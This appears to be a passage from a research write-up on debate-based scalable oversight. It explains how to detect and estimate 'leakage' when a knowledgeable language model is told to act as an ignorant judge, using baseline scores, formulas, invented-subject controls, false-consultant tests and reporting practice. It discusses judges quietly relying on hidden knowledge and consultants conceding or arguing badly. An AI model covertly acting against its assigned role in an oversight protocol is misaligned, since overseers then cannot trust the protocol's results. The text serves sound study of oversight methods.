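A judge that knows nothing should choose correctly between two options about half the time. A higher score is the usual sign of leakage. A score far below 50% is also a warning, because a judge can't reliably avoid the right answer without some idea of what it is.

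Some judges score above 50% without any leakage, though. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the question and answers were right 60% of the time. They had almost certainly never read the stories, most of which date from the 1950s to the 1970s. Khan and colleagues had also kept only questions that most readers got wrong after a quick look at the text. Some of the margin above 50% may be luck, but a wrong answer can also be recognizable from its wording, or sound less like something that would happen in a story. A chemistry layperson can also use ordinary knowledge, such as that bleach is dangerous to drink.

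So the better reference point is *n*, the score of a judge that really is ignorant, which is not always 50%. The direct way to measure *n* is to ask the questions to a few dozen people who never studied chemistry. An easier check on the wording is to show the model the two answers without the question. If it still picks the right one, the answers contain a clue. This only works when the answers are fragments such as "the second flask", because a model that knows chemistry can recognise a true complete claim without the question.

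A judge can also pass this test without being ignorant. If it leaks on half the questions and overacts on the other half, its accuracy may still average 50%. Claude Sonnet 4's runs with an assigned belief also averaged about 50%, although the judge was far from guessing. Separate scores for each subject, and for questions the model can and can't answer without the instruction, would expose some of these cases.

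This test measures only the leakage that occurs before the judge reads any arguments. Even a judge that passes honestly may leak later, because the arguments can remind it of facts that the question alone did not. It could score 50% on the bare questions and still base a third of its verdicts on memory once it reads the transcripts.

### The same questions without the instruction

Next, the experimenter deletes the instruction to act as a layperson and asks the same questions again. The new score, *k*, shows how much knowledge the instruction had to suppress. If *k* is also close to 50%, the model doesn't know the answers and the instruction is unnecessary.

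If *k* is high, the two scores give an estimate of the leakage rate. The judge's accuracy under the instruction, *A*, is a mixture of verdicts it reached as it would have without the instruction and verdicts it guessed:

*A* = *L* × *k* + (1 − *L*) × 0.5

Solving for *L* gives:

*L* = (*A* − 0.5) / (*k* − 0.5)

If the instructed judge is right 68% of the time, the uninstructed one is right 95% of the time, and novices are assumed to score 50%, the leakage rate is (0.68 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5), or 40%. If real novices would score 60% on these questions, the estimate falls to (0.68 − 0.6) / (0.95 − 0.6), or about 23%. A modest error in the assumed novice score can therefore nearly double the estimate.

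The uninstructed score has to come from the same kind of question as the instructed one. For a judge that chooses between two answers, *k* should be its accuracy at choosing between two answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports how often each judge can solve the tasks alone, which was only 12.5% for Gemini 3 Flash on a set of visual logic puzzles. That is a good measure of how hard the puzzles are, but a model that can't produce an answer may still recognise it next to a wrong one. The amount of reasoning should also be the same with and without the instruction.

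The formula can also give impossible results. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time with no assigned belief and 13% of the time with a false one, which gives a leakage rate of about −105%. A negative rate means the prompt pushed the judge towards wrong answers, so 50% was not the right reference for that judge.

A second estimate uses agreement instead of accuracy. The experimenter counts how often the instructed judge picks the same answer as the uninstructed one, whether or not the answer is right. A judge that guesses independently will agree half the time, and a judge that leaks on a share *L* of the questions will agree on all of those and on half the rest. If *G* is the share of matching answers, then:

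*L* = 2*G* − 1

Agreement on 70% of questions again gives 40%. This version also catches leaked knowledge that is wrong, such as a popular misconception, which lowers accuracy but still makes the two sets of answers match. But clues in the wording affect both sets of answers the same way, so they raise agreement even when the judge isn't leaking.

### How many questions

A guessing judge will sometimes beat 50% by luck, so the experimenter needs enough questions to tell luck from leakage. If the judge's true accuracy is a distance *d* from 50%, the number required is roughly:

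questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's *power*), and 0.25 is the variance of a single coin toss. The table assumes that leaked verdicts are right 95% of the time and that novices score 50%.

| Judge's true accuracy without arguments | Leakage rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 40% | about 60 |
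| 60% | 22% | about 196 |
| 55% | 11% | about 784 |
| 52.25% | 5% | about 3,900 |

Detecting a leakage rate half as large takes four times as many questions. Estimating the rate takes more questions than detecting it. With 200 questions, an accuracy of 68% is consistent with a leakage rate anywhere from about 26% to 54%, even if *k* is known exactly.

The test is usually meant to show that the judge is not leaking, and a score that doesn't differ significantly from 50% is weak evidence of that if the sample is small. A judge that gets exactly half of 196 questions right could still have a true accuracy of 57%, which corresponds to a leakage rate of 16%. With 784 questions, the upper limit on the leakage rate falls to about 8%.

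Published baselines often use fewer questions than this. The 48% that Khan and colleagues report for their naive model judge appears to come from the 47 questions they reserved for the human experiment, so the true figure could be anywhere from 34% to 62%. They repeated the comparison on 400 questions, which narrows the uncertainty to about 5 points either way, and debate still beat the naive judge.

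The human figure of 60% comes from 480 judgements of only 24 questions. Its margin of error would be about 4 points if the judgements were all independent, and about 20 if everyone who saw a question gave the same answer. The actual margin is somewhere in between, so an experimenter should resample whole questions when calculating the interval, as Lee and colleagues did with their items. Swapping the positions of the answers is a useful check on bias, but it doesn't add questions.

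Comparing scores on two sets of questions takes more questions than comparing one score with a fixed 50%. Detecting a difference between 60% on one set and 50% on another takes about 385 questions in each. Scores from small groups of people vary just as much. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* calculated that it needed at least 200 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, and recruited 507. These were split over five conditions, with 92 people in the plain debate group, and 92 people guessing at random could score anywhere from 40% to 60%.

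### Real subjects and invented ones

To find leakage that the arguments themselves bring out, the experimenter has to compare whole debates about real chemistry with ones about invented chemistry, which the judge can't remember.

To test for leakage, the experimenter could make up a solvent called torvexane and write a page about its boiling point, the metals it corrodes and what it does to skin. Only the debaters read the page. Each question about torvexane matches one about a real solvent such as acetone, with a fact sheet of the same length. An ignorant judge should do equally well on both sets, so a higher score on acetone suggests leakage. If the judge is right 77% of the time on the real subjects and 65% on the invented ones, and would be right 95% of the time when openly using its knowledge, the leakage rate is (0.77 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65), or 40%. Because the judge reads a full debate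 each time, this rate includes knowledge that the arguments prompted it to recall.

The debates over science-fiction stories are a partial precedent, since the judges could not work out the answers from what they knew about the world. But those experiments had no matching set of true stories for comparison. *SynthWorlds* (2025) describes a way to build both sets automatically. It produces two parallel collections of linked documents, each document about one person, place or thing. One collection uses real names, so a model's stored knowledge may help, and the other uses invented names, so it shouldn't. The difference in a model's performance between them measures how much the stored knowledge contributes. *SynthWorlds* tests reasoning and doesn't involve a model pretending to be ignorant, but an experimenter could run the same debates over both collections.

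Changing only the names may not be enough. In Lopez-Lira and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o recognised a furniture company from a few anonymous paragraphs, and a judge might recognise acetone from its boiling point. It would leak on both sets, and the gap between them would be too small to show the full leakage. The experimenter can prevent this by changing the facts as well, but the new facts must be plausible or anyone would reject them.

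The debaters can also cause a less obvious false alarm. They too know real chemistry from training, so they may argue better about acetone than about torvexane, where they have only one page to work from. If this helps the honest debater more, the judge will be more accurate on real subjects even if it knows nothing. One solution is to generate the debate once, about the real solvent, and then replace the names and numbers in the transcript. This keeps the arguments identical but makes the judge more likely to recognise the subject. Running both versions would show whether the choice matters.

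Lay knowledge can also create a gap. Many people know that nail varnish remover contains acetone, so even a perfect imitation of a layperson would do slightly better on questions about acetone than on questions about the other solvent. Using only questions that ordinary people couldn't answer about either solvent avoids this problem.

The forecasting experiments used events from after the training cutoff instead of invented facts. For chemistry, an experimenter could use newly published results, which are real and so don't need to be checked for plausibility. But it would be hard to find several hundred that make good debate questions. New findings also tend to be harder than textbook ones, so a judge could score higher on the textbook questions for that reason alone, and the gap would look like leakage.

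### Wrong arguments and altered passages

A judge that doesn't know the answer has to rely on the arguments it is given, so another test is to have a consultant argue for the wrong answer unopposed and count how often the judge accepts it.

An ignorant judge won't accept the wrong answer every time, because some false arguments are unconvincing to anybody. The experimenter therefore needs to know how often it would accept such arguments on subjects it can't know, such as torvexane. If that rate is *a* and the rate on real subjects is *b*, then:

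*L* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* − (1 − *k*))

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of false arguments about invented solvents but only 38% of those about real ones, and its stored knowledge is right 95% of the time. If it always used that knowledge, it would accept only 5% of the false arguments about real solvents, a drop of 55 percentage points. The actual drop is 22 points, so the leakage rate is 22/55, or 40%.

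*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* includes a similar condition called *Propaganda*. The judge hears only one side in the first run and is given the other side in a second. The benchmark uses the difference between the two runs to measure how much an AI system gains by being honest, not to look for leakage. Its demonstration used 100 school mathematics problems with invented wrong answers, and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Mathematics would be a poor choice for detecting leakage, since a judge can reject a wrong answer by solving the problem. A leakage test needs questions that reasoning alone can't settle.

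The experimenter can also make the false arguments gradually more convincing. Khan and colleagues had consultants write several versions of each argument and used the one a separate model rated most persuasive. As the consultants improved, they convinced the judge more often, and its accuracy fell. A consultant that always convinces the judge leaves it at 50% accuracy, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. A leaking judge's accuracy would level off higher. If it answers from its own knowledge on 40% of questions and that knowledge is right 95% of the time, its accuracy would fall no lower than 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 68%. If accuracy levels off well above 50% while the arguments keep improving, the judge is probably drawing on something other than the arguments.

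The main source of false alarms is consultants that argue badly on purpose, or at least without conviction. Khan and colleagues found that models often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, and that a small change to the consultant's prompt led to concessions on another 3% of questions. Concessions are probably more common on real subjects, where the consultant knows the truth, than on invented ones. A judge isn't leaking when it rejects a consultant that has just admitted being wrong, so the experimenter should remove these transcripts before comparing the two rates.

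A judge can accept a false argument even when it knows the right answer, so this test can underestimate how much it knows. After consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% even when its prompt stated a true belief about the subject. Khan and colleagues' model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, although their instructions told them not to.

In another test, the experimenter gives the judge a textbook passage with one fact changed and asks it to decide the debate by the passage. A leaking judge may rule for the debater whose answer is actually true, whereas an ignorant judge has no reason to doubt the passage. The swapped reference answers in *Judging Against the Reference* are a version of this test, and Lee and colleagues found that judges overrode them more often when the fact was well known.

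If a judge resists altered facts more often when they are well known, that suggests it is using stored knowledge, because a careless judge would misread passages about obscure and famous facts equally often. But laypeople also know the most popular facts. Anyone would object to a passage stating that water boils at 40°C at sea level, so the experimenter should alter only facts that a layperson couldn't check.

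### Confidence and mistakes

The most expensive test uses real novices. People who never studied chemistry judge the same debates as the model, and the experimenter compares their confidence and their wrong verdicts with the model's.

Novices should be close to undecided before they read any argument, and the human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment usually were. A model that is 90% sure of an answer before the debate begins may know something about the subject, or it may just be overconfident. Khan and colleagues found that human judges of debates were underconfident, while GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident. It sometimes reversed its verdict when they swapped the positions of the two answers, and in about a quarter of those cases it was still more than 98% confident. A model like this would look knowledgeable on subjects it knew nothing about. It is safer to compare the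 model's confidence on different subjects. If it is surer about acetone than about torvexane before reading any argument, general overconfidence can't explain the difference.

A judge that is acting ignorant can fake its confidence more easily than its mistakes. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts by their human judges. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% it had failed to answer its opponent properly (a verdict could have several causes). The judge's own mistaken intuition played a part in only 5%. People who don't know the subject go wrong mainly when the honest side argues badly, as they should.

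A leaking judge will get many debates right even when the honest side argues badly. These correct verdicts are therefore the most informative, and an experimenter who reads only the judge's errors will miss them. The experimenter can find them by having someone who doesn't know the verdicts or the right answers rate which side argued better. If the model keeps siding with the truth in debates where the honest side did worse and the human novices were misled, it probably isn't relying on the transcript.

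Comparing verdicts one at a time matters because overall scores can match by accident. The personas that Rahman and colleagues used, for example, raised a judge's accuracy in debates without bringing its verdicts closer to people's. But a mismatch with people isn't proof of leakage. Models reason differently from people, so even a model that really knew no chemistry would make some mistakes that no person would. This test works best as a supplement to the comparison with invented subjects, where the judge's reasoning is the same on both sides.

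### What to report

Some experimenters will use a prompted judge anyway, because human judges are too expensive or no hidden document suits the question. They should describe it as a knowledgeable model told to act ignorant, not as a non-expert, and publish the full instruction and the exact model version.

A reader needs at least the judge's two scores without arguments, one with the instruction to act ignorant and one without it. The reader also needs the number of different questions and separate figures for each subject, since leakage in the forecasting experiments was much worse for politics than for business. Results on invented subjects would be better still.

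*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is a good example to follow for the rest, although its judges were weaker models, not capable ones told to act ignorant. It reports how well each judge does alone and includes a condition in which the judge sees a proposed answer without any arguments about it. It compares protocols only on questions that every protocol completed, and gives intervals for the differences. For the two pairs of models where debate made no difference, it includes a power calculation, which shows whether the experiment was large enough to detect one.

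Researchers should also count refusals and unusable answers. Lee and colleagues discarded 453 of their 145,560 ratings because the reply contained no valid number, which is too few to matter. A judge in a debate might refuse more often, and if it refuses mainly on questions where it struggles to act ignorant, dropping those questions will make the instruction look more successful than it was.

Experimenters may be tempted to correct the judge's accuracy for leakage. Rearranging the mixture formula gives the accuracy, *t*, that a truly ignorant judge would have had:

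*t* = (observed accuracy − *L* × *k*) / (1 − *L*)

The result depends heavily on the leakage rate, which nobody knows precisely. For a judge that is right 77% of the time after a debate and whose stored knowledge is right 95% of the time, the formula gives the following figures.

| Assumed leakage rate | Accuracy of an ignorant judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77% |
| 20% | 72.5% |
| 40% | 65% |
| 60% | 50% |

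The same 77% could result from a useful debate or a worthless one. If the experimenter measured the leakage rate only on questions without arguments, the true rate during a debate could easily be higher. A range of corrected figures therefore reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure.

An experimenter comparing protocols can report how much leakage would erase the difference between them. In the earlier example of a judge that scored 80% after debates and 74% after consultancies, leakage rates of 50% and 30%, respectively, would be enough. Readers can compare these rates with the leakage measured on real and invented subjects to decide whether to believe the result.
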